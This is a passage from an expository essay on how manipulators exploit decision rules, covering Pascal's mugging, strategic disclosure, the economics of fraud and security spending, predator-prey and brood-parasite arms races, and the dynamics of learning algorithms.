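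The rule here is expected-utility maximisation, of which causal and evidential decision theory are both versions. The reasoner multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up, and picks the action with the highest total. For an offer that costs c and promises a reward X, which the mugger delivers with probability p(X),

expected gain = p(X) × X − c.

In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger first asks the agent how likely he is to honour whatever deal he is about to offer. The agent answers one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for $20 and promises $100 quadrillion in return. The expected reward is $100 and the expected gain is $80, so the agent hands over the money. The mugger can repeat the offer until the agent has nothing left. An agent that halves its estimate after each broken promise does no better, since the mugger can double the next promise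 at no cost.

People have proposed several repairs, but a manipulator who knows about a repair can sometimes exploit the repair itself. One proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a friend who ignores any probability of 1 in 20 or less. You offer him a game with a twenty-sided die. He wins a penny on any roll from 1 to 19 and loses everything he owns on a 20. He treats a 20 as impossible, so he keeps playing, and on average he wins 19 pennies before he is ruined. The same game works against a lower threshold if the die has more sides.

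Another proposal is to cap the value of any result. With a cap of 20 billion and a price of $20, the mugger has to convince the agent that his chance of delivering is better than one in a billion, however much he promises. This stops him from winning just by naming larger numbers. But an agent that had reached its cap would have no reason to do anything more. It is also hard to say where the cap should be, because the mugging still works if it is too high and the agent gives up too early if it is too low.

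A third repair makes the probability fall as the promise grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for this, in a version where the mugger threatens to hurt enormous numbers of people. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others, so your chance of being one of them should be correspondingly small, perhaps one in 20 quadrillion. The expected reward then stays the same as the promise grows, and the mugger gains nothing by raising it. But similar reasoning would give humanity at most a one-in-hundreds-of-billions chance of doing anything about global warming, because it would affect so many future people.

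How fast the probability falls also matters. If it falls more slowly than the promise grows, some larger promise will always work. If it falls faster, the mugger can ask for a penny 2,000 times, with a small promise each time, and may get $20 from an agent who would have refused the same bargain as a single deal. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* therefore favours a probability that falls in exact proportion as the promise grows.

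*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) presents these repairs as a dialogue that comes close to the arms race the commenter described. Pascal sets the probability that the mugger will deliver x promised days of bliss at 1/[10⁶ × (x + 1,000)], so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise n days with probability 1/2ⁿ, which makes the whole offer worth about a billionth of a day.

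The mugger answers that whenever he promises n days, 2ⁿ colleagues silently promise the same. Their number exactly cancels the 1/2ⁿ in Pascal's calculation, so the expected reward becomes

sum over n of n/[10⁶ × (n + 1,000)].

The terms of this sum approach one millionth rather than zero, so the sum has no upper limit. Pascal thinks the colleagues are very unlikely to exist, so he divides the sum by 1,000 quadrillion, but it still has no upper limit. He then puts 2ˣ in the denominator of his probability function, which makes the offer almost worthless again. The mugger complains that Pascal is choosing functions just to avoid paying, and hints that his boss has even greater powers.

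Hiller and Hasan end the contest with a "many muggers" reply. Some other stranger in the alley might reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet. The mugger draws Pascal's attention to the remote possibilities in which paying brings a fortune, and Pascal overlooks the equally remote ones in which refusing does. If the two sets cancel out, paying just loses him the wallet. Unlike the friend with the die, Pascal doesn't have to ignore small probabilities in general. A small chance that the mugger will knock him out still counts, because he can reduce it by stepping back.

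The mugger objects that his promise should make his reward at least slightly more likely than one from a stranger. Hiller and Hasan reply with Bayes' theorem. A person without vast powers is more likely to ask for a wallet than a being who has them, so the request is evidence that the mugger lacks them. If a con artist were 100 times as likely as such a being to make the request, hearing it would divide the odds that the mugger has the powers by 100.

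That lowers the chance that the mugger is genuine, but it doesn't show that the two sets of possibilities balance. He may still have the powers, and he has promised to reward Pascal for paying, while nobody has promised a reward for refusing. Suppose the promise is 1,000 quadrillion days and Pascal values his wallet at one day. The calculation then favors paying if paying is more likely than refusing to bring the reward, by more than one in 1,000 quadrillion. Hiller and Hasan claim that Pascal has no reason to think either set is worth more, and their reply depends on the two sets balancing almost exactly. They acknowledge that Yudkowsky, who posed the problem in 2007, did not think this kind of answer resolved it.

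The commenter who compared the mugger to a Nigerian prince avoided these calculations by reasoning backwards from the prince's last move, which is to keep the money whatever he promised. But an expected-utility maximiser who assigns any fixed positive probability to the prince being honest must still multiply that probability by the value of what he promises.

The commenter's argument is right, though, that the mugger chooses the promised sum strategically. A liar can name any sum, and if he knows the victim's formula, he will name one that makes it come out in his favour. We should therefore expect a liar to promise just enough, so such a promise gives no reason to believe him, and refusing is the best reply to a mugger who offers nothing else. This supports assigning lower probabilities to larger promises, although it doesn't settle how fast the probability should fall.

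### Telling a cautious player the truth

*Maximin* is the rule of picking the action whose worst possible result is best. A reasoner who follows it never pays Pascal's mugger, because the worst result of paying is losing the money. The checker's guarantee against the forger also relies on maximin, but the rule can hurt a reasoner whose interests are not strictly opposed to the other side's.

*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a cautious player A, who doesn't know whether B is rational and so treats every move open to B as possible. B knows how A decides. Before play begins, B may announce some of its later moves, but it must keep to what it announces.

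In their first example, A goes left or right, and B then picks one of two results.

| A's move | A's payoff at worst | What B would actually choose |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |
| Right | 1 | A gets 3, B gets 2 |

Without any announcement, A compares the worst case on the left, 0, with the worst case on the right, 1, and goes right. B then makes the choice that suits it best, and A gets 3. But B would get 3 on the left, which it prefers, so it announces that if A goes left, it will choose the result that gives A 2. The announcement is true, and B loses nothing by it, since B would have made that choice anyway. The worst case on the left is now 2, which beats the 1 on the right, so A goes left. The announcement has raised A's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2 but lowered its actual payoff from 3 to 2.

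The trick depends on the payoffs. If B's preferred result on the left gave A 0, announcing it would leave A's worst case there at 0, and A would still go right.

Longer games give B more scope to steer A. Artemov and Prud'homme consider games in which each player moves n times and has two options at each move. They call an outcome *inducible* if A would keep to the path leading there once it knew B's moves along that path. They prove that B can bring about any inducible outcome by announcing its own moves on the path, which takes at most n announcements. When n is 10, the game has 4¹⁰ possible endings, or about a million, and ten true sentences are enough to steer A to any inducible one. Finding the most profitable path may still be hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with n.

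B can reduce A's payoff to what A could originally guarantee, but no lower, because a true announcement only removes possibilities from A's calculation and so can never lower that guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, A's payoffs at the 16 endings run from 0 to 15 and its original guarantee is 10. The inducible outcomes give A 10, 11, 14 or 15.

For that reason, one could deny that B exploited A. A wanted a guarantee and got a better one. But A ended up with less than it would have had if B had said nothing, and B chose what to say with that result in mind. If A knows B's payoffs and trusts B to pursue them, it can work backwards to find that going left yields 2 and going right yields 3, so it learns nothing new from the announcement. Without that knowledge, A's best reply is to ask what B would do on the right. A truthful answer would lead A to go right after all, but the model doesn't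 require B to answer truthfully.

### How the manipulator's move depends on the rule

In all four cases, the manipulator chose a move because of the reasoner's decision rule, and the reasoner misunderstands that connection. The causal buyer treats the contents of the boxes as fixed when comparing purchases, although the seller filled them to suit the purchase he foresaw. The evidential trader reasons as if paying had some bearing on the scandal, when its readiness to pay instead determines whether the letter arrives if there is no scandal. The mugger's victim treats the promised sum as a fact about the world, although the mugger picked it to fit the victim's formula. The cautious player considers what B has ruled out, but not why B spoke about the left and kept quiet about the right.

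A reasoner can avoid the first three losses by asking what the manipulator would have done if the reasoner had followed a different rule. Functional decision theory tries to build this question into its rule. The reasoner then tosses a coin or leaves the boxes alone, refuses the letter, and refuses the mugger, and can publish all three answers. A seller who knows that the buyer will toss a coin still cannot predict the result, and neither the blackmailer nor the mugger can gain anything from someone who never pays. These particular contests therefore end after the reasoner changes method once. The cautious player's problem is harder, because working out why B spoke requires some knowledge of what B wants, which a better decision rule cannot supply.

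## Is every exploitation worth preventing?

A causal reasoner who keeps buying empty boxes can stop losing by tossing a coin, which costs nothing. Most defences cost something, though. The second premise of the arms-race argument is that a loss makes the reasoner change its method, and that depends on whether the change costs less than the loss. At the refund desk, the shop did best by tolerating £1,000 of fraud a year. In that example, opening a kettle always exposed a false claim and never led the shop to reject an honest one, but real checks miss some scams and reject some good offers, such as the $20 that the man dressed as a tramp offered to passers-by, who refused it.

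### A dealer in second-hand phones

Suppose a dealer buys second-hand phones by post for £100 each. A genuine phone resells for £110, and a fake is worthless. For £1, the dealer can test a phone before paying. The test catches 90 per cent of fakes but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine phones.

In general, let q be the share of offers that are scams, g the value of a genuine offer and L the loss from a scam. A check costs c, catches a share h of scams, and wrongly rejects a share f of genuine offers. The average results per offer are then

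accept everything: (1 − q)g − qL

check everything: (1 − q)(1 − f)g − q(1 − h)L − c.

Subtracting the first from the second, checking is better when

qhL > (1 − q)fg + c.

The left side is the loss that checking prevents, and the right side is the profit lost to false alarms plus the cost of the check. For the dealer, the condition is 90q > 0.5(1 − q) + 1, so testing pays only if more than about 1.7 per cent of the phones are fake. The dealer can also refuse every phone and neither make nor lose money.

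| Share of fakes | Profit on 1,000 phones, buying all | Profit on 1,000 phones, testing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £8,900 | £8,305 |
| 5% | £4,500 | £7,525 |
| 20% | −£12,000 | £4,600 |
| 50% | −£45,000 | −£1,250 |

With 1 per cent fakes, the dealer loses £1,000 to scammers. Testing would prevent £900 of that loss, but the tests would cost £1,000 and the false alarms another £495. So even a dealer who knows exactly how the scam works does best to let it continue. Once about 44 per cent of the phones are fake, the dealer loses money even with testing and should stop buying.

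A test that catches more fakes isn't always better. Suppose a stricter test catches 99 per cent of fakes but rejects 20 per cent of genuine phones. It earns more than buying every phone only when more than 3 per cent are fake, and when 5 per cent are fake, it earns about £1,000 less per 1,000 phones than the ordinary test. The same trade-off applies to an agent that has a built-in test for being exploited, because that test will also sometimes give false alarms.

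### The scammer's costs

So far the share of fakes has been fixed, but scammers will send more fakes if they pay and fewer if they don't. Suppose a convincing fake costs £50 to make, and the scammer loses that money whether or not the dealer buys it. If the dealer tests a share m of the phones, the scammer's average gain is

100(1 − 0.9m) − 50.

This is zero when m is 5/9, or about 56 per cent. If the dealer tests more than that, scammers give up, and if the dealer tests less, more of them join in. The dealer wants to test every phone when more than 1.7 per cent are fake and none when fewer are. In equilibrium, about 1.7 per cent of the phones are fake and the dealer tests about 56 per cent of them. The dealer earns an average of £8.18 a phone instead of the £10 possible without fakes, but has no reason to do more to prevent them.

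The dealer's costs determine how many fakes there are, and the scammers' costs determine how many phones the dealer tests. Bigger losses therefore need not lead to a lasting increase in defence. Suppose the batteries in the fakes sometimes catch fire, so that each fake now costs the dealer £1,000 on average, although the scammer still gets only £100. At first the dealer tests every phone. Scammers leave until only about one phone in 600 is fake, and then the dealer can go back to testing 56 per cent. The tenfold increase in the loss from each scam has reduced the number of scams, but has left the amount of testing and the total loss to scams almost unchanged.

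These results assume that scammers can enter freely and know roughly how often the dealer tests. If only a few scammers are in the trade, the share of fakes may never reach 1.7 per cent, in which case the dealer never tests.

### Attacks that never happen

Online fraud suggests that the attacker's costs matter as much outside the model. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) observes that most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, which is hard to explain if security is only as good as its weakest link, since most people have a weak link somewhere. The paper's explanation is that someone who attacks users in bulk needs to profit on average across everyone attacked. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts they would open are worth.

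Suppose it costs a fraudster £1 to find out a dog's name, and one name in 10,000 opens an account containing £500. A million names would cost him £1 million and bring in £50,000. Every customer who uses a dog's name as a password has an exploitable method, and the fraudster knows it, but he would lose money trying to exploit them.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so she has to choose victims who are worth more to her than average. She can do this only if wealth is concentrated and she can see who has it. A person with an ordinary bank balance therefore has little to fear from a targeted attacker, even if they would be an easy victim.

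Even a scalable attack can have laborious later stages. The email from a Nigerian prince costs almost nothing to send, but answering each reply takes work, and most people who reply never pay. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats those who reply but never pay as the scammer's false positives. Like the dealer, the scammer has to pick out a few people from many with an imperfect test.

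The far-fetched story helps with the sorting. Suppose a reply costs the scammer £20 in correspondence and a victim eventually pays £2,000. If a plausible email draws 10,000 replies, including 50 from people who will pay, the scammer spends £200,000 to collect £100,000. If an absurd email draws 500 replies, including 40 from people who will pay, he spends £10,000 to collect £80,000. By telling a story that most people laugh at, he gets the most gullible to pick themselves out. (Herley infers this from the economics, not from anything scammers have said about their methods.)

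The sorting gets much harder as victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, making viable victims ten times rarer cuts the number the scammer finds by a factor of 1,000. If victims are rare enough, he may be unable to start, because he must sort accurately to profit but can learn to do so only by finding many victims. People who have never thought about fraud can then be safe because there are too few of them to be worth looking for.

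### How much a firm should spend

Where attacks happen, a firm still has to decide how much to spend on stopping them. The standard model is from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the chance of a successful attack, but by less than the previous dollar did. The firm should keep spending until another dollar saves less than a dollar of expected loss.

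In one of their examples, the first $100,000 of spending halves the expected loss, and $200,000 cuts it to a third. If E is the expected loss without any extra security and z is the spending, the firm wants to minimise

E/(1 + z/100,000) + z.

The best amount to spend, z, is 100,000 × [√(E/100,000) − 1], where E is the expected loss. If the expected loss is $400,000, the firm should spend $100,000, 25 per cent of that, and accept the remaining $200,000 loss. If it is $200,000, the firm should spend about $41,000. If it is $100,000 or less, the firm should spend nothing, because the first dollar spent would reduce the loss by at most a dollar.

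In Gordon and Loeb's second family of examples, very vulnerable assets are expensive to protect. Suppose the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one, is $400,000, and spending $100,000 on security squares the probability that an attempt succeeds. If that probability starts at 0.4, the expected loss is $160,000 and the firm should spend about $42,000. If it starts at 0.8, the expected loss doubles to $320,000, but the first dollar of security saves only about 71 cents, so the firm should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell a division when the news is almost public and there are too many possible leaks to be worth preventing.

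In both families, the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent. Gordon and Loeb proved this limit only for these families and left open whether it held more widely, though people often repeat it as a general rule. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) showed that it doesn't. Willemson considers threats that a firm can remove almost completely for a fixed sum, and finds cases that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but where the best spending is close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. If one smoothness condition is relaxed slightly, the figure can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. This happens when every dollar, down to nearly the last one needed, saves only a little more than a dollar.

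The limit on spending that still holds is the expected loss, since nobody should pay more for a defence than it could save. Even that limit applies to only one decision at a time. If attackers find a way round a defence that cost $100,000, the firm faces the loss again and may then be right to spend another $100,000. Gordon and Loeb's model can't predict how often this will happen, because it covers a single period and holds the probability of an attack fixed. It also leaves out fixed costs and catastrophic losses, and a cautious firm would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe.

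### The rabbit and the fox

Dawkins and Krebs (1979) examine a similar question about predators and prey in *Arms races between and within species*. They describe an evolutionary arms race as a series of adaptations and counter-adaptations that can escalate out of control. Under their *life-dinner principle*, the side with more to lose may pull ahead. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so natural selection should favour speed more strongly in rabbits. If the principle applies to exploitation, victims with a lot to lose should out-adapt manipulators with little to gain.

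The principle compares the stakes in one encounter, but selection also depends on how often encounters happen. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both into a model. Each of Nᵧ predators attacks one of Nₓ prey at a rate a, and a share p of attacks succeed. Prey and predators die of other causes at rates μₓ and μᵧ, and b measures how quickly a predator starves when its hunts fail. McLean and colleagues measure selection by how much longer an animal would live, in proportion, if its odds in an encounter improved slightly. Selection is stronger on the prey when

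b < (ap)² × (Nᵧ/Nₓ) × (μᵧ/μₓ).

Suppose a, μₓ and μᵧ are all 1, half of all attacks succeed, and b is 0.1. With equal numbers of rabbits and foxes, the right side is 0.25, and selection on rabbits is twice as strong as on foxes. With ten rabbits to each fox, the right side drops to 0.025, and selection on rabbits is less than a third as strong as on foxes. A caught rabbit still dies, but most rabbits now die of something else. Biologists call this the *rare-enemy principle*. A scarcity of foxes has the same effect here as a low share of fakes in the dealer's problem.

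In a second model, McLean and colleagues let running speeds evolve. If predators are rare enough, they can become so much faster than their prey that almost every attack succeeds, and the prey never catch up. A rabbit much slower than every fox gains almost nothing from being slightly faster, just as Gordon and Loeb's very vulnerable firm gains too little from its first dollar of security spending. Both species keep getting faster in this model, and the gap between them often settles at a constant size, but speeds keep rising only because the model includes no penalty for running faster.

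### Eggs in other birds' nests

Cuckoos and cowbirds are brood parasites, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. According to *Evolutionary significance of antiparasite, antipredator and learning phenotypes of avian nest defence* (2018), yellow warblers with a cowbird in the nest seldom raise more than one chick of their own, compared with three or four otherwise, and a young cuckoo throws out a reed warbler's whole brood. Yet many hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own.

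There are two main explanations for why hosts accept the egg. On the *evolutionary lag* account, hosts would do better to reject it but haven't had enough time to evolve the habit, so the loss is driving an arms race that has only just begun. On the *equilibrium* account, rejecting the egg does hosts more harm than good, so the loss can continue indefinitely without hosts evolving a defence.

Rejecting eggs can harm hosts. They sometimes throw out one of their own eggs by mistake, and Baltimore orioles often damage their own eggs while removing a cowbird's. These losses correspond to the dealer's false alarms and the price of the test. But *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* (2016) reports that studies of most host species have found no such losses, which counts against the equilibrium account as a general explanation.

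If hosts balance the drawbacks of defence against the losses from parasitism, they should also reject more eggs where parasites are more common. Evidence for this is mixed. *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts* (2024) compares magpie-robins with shamas, which suffer less from cuckoos. Magpie-robins rejected about half of the model eggs that experimenters put in or beside their nests, while shamas rejected between 13 and 23 per cent. But *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* (2023) found strong rejection in three species that cuckoos rarely use. The defence may remain from a time when their ancestors faced more cuckoos. If keeping it does the birds almost no harm, selection against it would be weak.

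Rejecting an egg may also provoke retaliation. Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested for this with prothonotary warblers in southern Illinois. Because the warblers accept cowbird eggs, the experimenters removed the eggs themselves from some nests but not others. They also shut cowbirds out of some of the nest boxes, which they had put on greased poles to keep out other predators. They followed 182 nests.

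| What happened to the nest | Nests | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
| Cowbird egg left in place, cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| No cowbird egg, cowbirds could enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbirds shut out | 32 | 0% |

Nests that lost the cowbird egg while cowbirds could return produced 60 per cent fewer young warblers than nests that kept it. Warblers that lost a nest usually built another, and cowbirds laid eggs in 85 per cent of the new nests. Nests with a cowbird egg were also safer than nests without one. Hoover and Robinson suggest that cowbirds sometimes destroy nests they have not laid in so that the owners will build again. They call this *farming*.

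The experiment is good evidence that cowbirds retaliated, since no nests were destroyed when cowbirds couldn't get in. But it followed only one nesting attempt for each pair, so it doesn't measure how many young a warbler that rejects cowbird eggs would raise over a season or a lifetime.

Evidence from other hosts is mixed. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, cite an earlier study of song sparrows in which fewer of the sparrows' own eggs produced nestlings after the cowbird egg was gone, as expected if cowbirds retaliate. They found the opposite in records of dark-eyed juncos at one site in Virginia, where the 116 nests from which researchers had removed cowbird eggs did better than the 46 in which they had left them. Only 5 of those 46 nests produced any young juncos, so a junco that accepted a cowbird egg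 to avoid retaliation would usually raise no young of its own anyway.

Juncos therefore seem likely to gain by rejecting the eggs, and cowbirds reached the area only in the 1960s, so lag is a plausible explanation. However, cowbird eggs look similar to junco eggs, and the researchers presumably didn't remove a junco egg by mistake, as a junco might. The data show the benefit of a perfect defence with no downside for the bird, and a real junco's defence might help it much less. The study also wasn't a designed experiment, because researchers had removed the eggs for other reasons as opportunities came up.

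A further difficulty for the arms-race argument is that retaliation works only if hosts respond to losses. A cowbird that wrecks a nest after losing its egg gains nothing unless the hosts build another or behave differently next time. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (2014) finds in a model that retaliation evolves when hosts can adjust their behaviour. The Max Planck Society's research summary, *Fear of the cuckoo mafia*, adds that the parasites must return to the same nests. So a loss may make a host change its method, as the second premise requires, but the change may be from rejecting eggs to accepting them.

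### When losses do drive escalation

Losses can still start an arms race if attacks are cheap compared with what they bring in, the losses are large enough to be worth preventing, and each improvement in defence saves more than it costs. Suppose the phone scammers learn to make a fake for £5 instead of £50. Even if the dealer tests every phone, one fake in ten gets through and earns £100. Testing no longer deters the scammers, because a fake brings in £10 on average, which is more than it costs to make.

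The scammers send more fakes until about 44 per cent of the phones are fake. At that point the dealer earns nothing by testing and would do just as well to refuse every phone. In equilibrium, the dealer tests half the phones and sends the other half back unopened. A fake then has a 5 per cent chance of success, which is just enough to cover its cost, and the dealer makes no profit.

A better test is now worth much more to the dealer. If it catches 96 per cent of fakes, with the same cost and the same false alarms, a fake that costs £5 to make brings in only £4. Most scammers leave, and the dealer's profit recovers to about £8.30 a phone. The dealer would pay almost that much for the improvement, which was worth about 11p a phone when fakes cost £50 to make. But a scammer who can make a fake for £3 can still profit against the new test, so the dealer will need one that catches 97 per cent.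 This is an arms race in the strict sense, because each side's improvement has made further spending worthwhile for the other.

Larger losses can have the same effect if the scammers also gain more. When the fakes caught fire, the dealer lost more but the scammers didn't gain more, and the amount of testing hardly changed. Suppose instead that the dealer buys phones for £1,000 and a fake still costs the scammers £50. Even if the dealer tests every phone, one fake in ten gets through, so the scammers take in an average of £100 per fake and testing can't keep them away.

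The race stops when the next improvement would cost more than it saves. False alarms often make it stop sooner, because a test strict enough to catch nearly every fake may also reject many genuine phones. The dealer can also leave the trade, so protection is never worth more than the £10 a phone that honest trade would bring in. Someone who refuses every Pascal's mugger gives up almost nothing, even though the mugger can make promises without spending anything. A bank that refused every payment to avoid fraud would have to give up its business, so it has reason to keep improving its checks for much longer.

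## What happens when both sides keep adapting?

The phone dealer could buy a better test, and the scammers could make a cheaper fake. In many contests, though, neither side can improve its tools, so each can change only how it chooses among the actions it already has. The last two premises of the arms-race argument are that the manipulator can beat every new method in turn and that neither side ever does better by stopping. Whether they hold depends on how the two sides adapt.

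### Chasing the last mistake

The checker loses 3 if a false A gets through and 1 if a false B does. Suppose the checker always corrects the last mistake by inspecting whichever document was false the day before. A forger who notices this falsifies the other one. The checker then inspects A and misses a false B one day, and inspects B and misses a false A the next. The losses alternate between 1 and 3, averaging 2 a day. The checker would lose 0.75 a day with the published mix, and only 1 a day by always inspecting A and learning nothing.

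The forger needs some foresight to take this much. If he just falsifies whichever document the checker ignored the day before, they repeat a four-day cycle with losses of 0, 1, 0 and 3, an average of 1 a day. Anticipating the checker doubles his takings, but he can't take more than that, because this checker always catches him if he falsifies the same document two days running.

The two sides cycle rather than escalate. The cycle lasts only while the checker's choices are predictable, so the checker could end it by switching to the published mix.

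### Circling the equilibrium

Suppose the checker doesn't know the right mix, and both sides learn with Hedge, the method that gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Each side adjusts to the other's current probabilities at the same small learning rate. At the start, the checker inspects A 50% of the time and the forger falsifies A 25% of the time.

Falsifying A then brings in 1.5 on average and falsifying B only 0.5, so the forger moves towards A. The checker responds by inspecting A more often. Once the checker inspects A more than three times in four, B becomes the better target and the forger moves back. The checker then relaxes about A, and the process starts again. If p is the probability that the checker inspects A and q the probability that the forger falsifies it, then for very small steps the quantity

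p³(1 − p) × q(1 − q)³

stays constant. The two sides therefore travel round a closed loop. The checker's probability swings between 50 and 92 per cent, and the forger's between 8 and 50 per cent.

Neither side settles at the equilibrium, but their averages over a full loop match it exactly. The forger's weights return to their starting values at the end of a loop, so falsifying A and falsifying B must have gained the forger the same amount overall. This means 3(1 − p) equals p on average, so the average of p is three-quarters. The same reasoning gives an average q of one-quarter, and the checker's average loss is 0.75.

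In practice, Hedge moves in discrete steps. Each step follows the loop's current direction, but the loop curves inwards, so the step ends slightly outside it and play spirals away from the equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras proved this in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018) for games whose equilibrium uses every action. "Multiplicative weights" is the general name for methods like Hedge.

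The averages still come close to the equilibrium if the learning rate suits the length of the contest. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) points out that this holds in zero-sum games for any two learners whose average regret shrinks towards zero (*no-regret* learners). The exploitability of the checker's average mix can't exceed the sum of the two sides' average regrets. With Hedge, that sum is at most about 0.035 a day over 10,000 days, so the average probability of inspecting A must be between 74 and 79 per cent.

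Some variants do settle down. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) studies players who estimate the opponent's best response to current play, then adjust to that estimate instead of to the last move. The paper proves that in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, play itself converges, as well as its average. This convergence requires both sides to use the method, and a forger gains nothing by using it, since he averages about 0.75 either way.

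Outside zero-sum games, even average play may not converge. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) cites a game with three actions per player in which average play under multiplicative weights never converges.

### Retraining

Many reasoners adapt by fitting a new model to new data, but each new model changes how people behave, and so changes the next batch of data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) work out when this process converges.

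Suppose an insurer knows that customers exaggerate their claims. It deducts the same sum from every claim, and each year it resets that sum to the previous year's average exaggeration. Customers exaggerate by £10 when there is no deduction, and by another 50p for every pound the insurer deducts. The deduction rises to £10, £15 and £17.50, and levels off at £20. If customers instead add £1.20 for every pound, the deduction still rises to £10 at first, but then goes to £22 and £36.40 and keeps growing without limit.

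Perdomo and colleagues' condition involves three numbers:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- γ measures how sharply the model's loss curves upwards around its best setting.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For an insurer that minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition holds when customers add less than a pound for every pound it deducts.

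A contest that will end can still look like an arms race for a long time. If customers add 90p for every pound, the deduction approaches a limit of £100 but takes 66 years to get within 10p of it. If they add 50p, the limit is £20 and the deduction gets within 10p of it in eight years.

The condition is sufficient, and Perdomo and colleagues show that the guarantee fails if any part of it is dropped. In their simplest counterexample, a model forecasts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one-half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. As with the rainmaker, a tiny change in the forecast can reverse the outcome. A checker who keeps correcting for the last mistake has the same problem, because the forger switches documents all at once.

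Honest people make the process more stable. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data of which only a part reacts to the model. If a share α doesn't react, each round shrinks the distance by a further factor of 1 − α. In the insurer's runaway case, suppose half the customers never exaggerate. Average exaggeration is then £5 plus 60p for every pound deducted, and the deduction levels off at £12.50. (The honest customers pay for this, since the insurer deducts £12.50 from their claims too.)

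Both sides can stop adapting while the reasoner is still doing badly. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model is close to the best one available when sensitivity is low, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can also converge to the worst one. The same thing can happen to a restaurant that chooses a quality θ each month, at a cost of θ²/2, and earns θ times its number of customers. The number of customers is 0.8 times last month's quality. If the restaurant takes that number as given each month, ignoring how its quality will affect the next month's number, its best choice is to set quality equal to it. Quality then falls by a fifth every month towards zero. Keeping quality constant would have earned 0.8θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.3θ² a month, so any constant quality above zero would have been better than zero.

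### The slower side leads

The restaurant could avoid this by changing quality rarely. If it held each level for a year, it could see how many customers that level eventually attracts and choose the one with the best long-run result. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies this effect when a decision-maker and the people it judges both keep learning. If the decision-maker updates much more slowly than those people, it acts as the leader, because they have time to respond fully to each rule before it changes, but if it updates much faster, it acts as the follower.

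In game theory, a player's *Stackelberg value* is the most it can get by committing to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, when the other side observes that strategy and gives its best response.

Following can be better than leading. If the checker and the forger could not randomise, a leading checker would inspect A and lose 1, while a following checker would see which document was false, inspect it and lose nothing. According to the paper, following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game. If both sides can randomise, the order doesn't matter. The paper also finds that in some standard learning problems, where the two sides' interests are not strictly opposed, both prefer the decision-maker to follow.

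Trying to adapt faster than the other side can therefore be a mistake. A tax office that rewrites its rules every week in response to the latest avoidance scheme puts itself in the follower's position. Whether that helps depends on the payoffs.

### When the manipulator knows how you learn

A reasoner who keeps learning has no fixed choice for a manipulator to discover, but the learning rule is itself a decision method, and the manipulator may know that. Deng and colleagues give a game in which this knowledge is very profitable. The manipulator chooses Top or Bottom, and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. In this version of their table, each cell gives the manipulator's payoff and then the learner's:

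| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The manipulator would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle, and then the manipulator loses 2. If the manipulator plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than zero whatever the learner does. Its Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

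To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most in total over all past rounds. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls this rule Follow the Leader. It isn't a no-regret rule, but Hedge behaves in nearly the same way once one action's total is far ahead of the rest.

In a contest of 1,000 rounds, the manipulator plays Top for the first 500. Left's total rises to 50, Right's stays at zero and Middle's falls to −500. The learner plays Left, and the manipulator earns nothing. The manipulator then plays Bottom for the rest of the contest. Left loses its lead within 50 rounds, but Middle's total takes all 500 to return to zero. Right therefore has the highest total for the last 450 rounds, so the learner plays Right and the manipulator earns 2 a round. That gives the manipulator 900 in total, an average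 of 0.9 a round over the whole contest.

The learner finishes with zero but has no regret, because no single action played throughout would have earned more. Middle and Right would each have earned zero, and Left would have lost 450. The learner would therefore pass any standard check on its performance.

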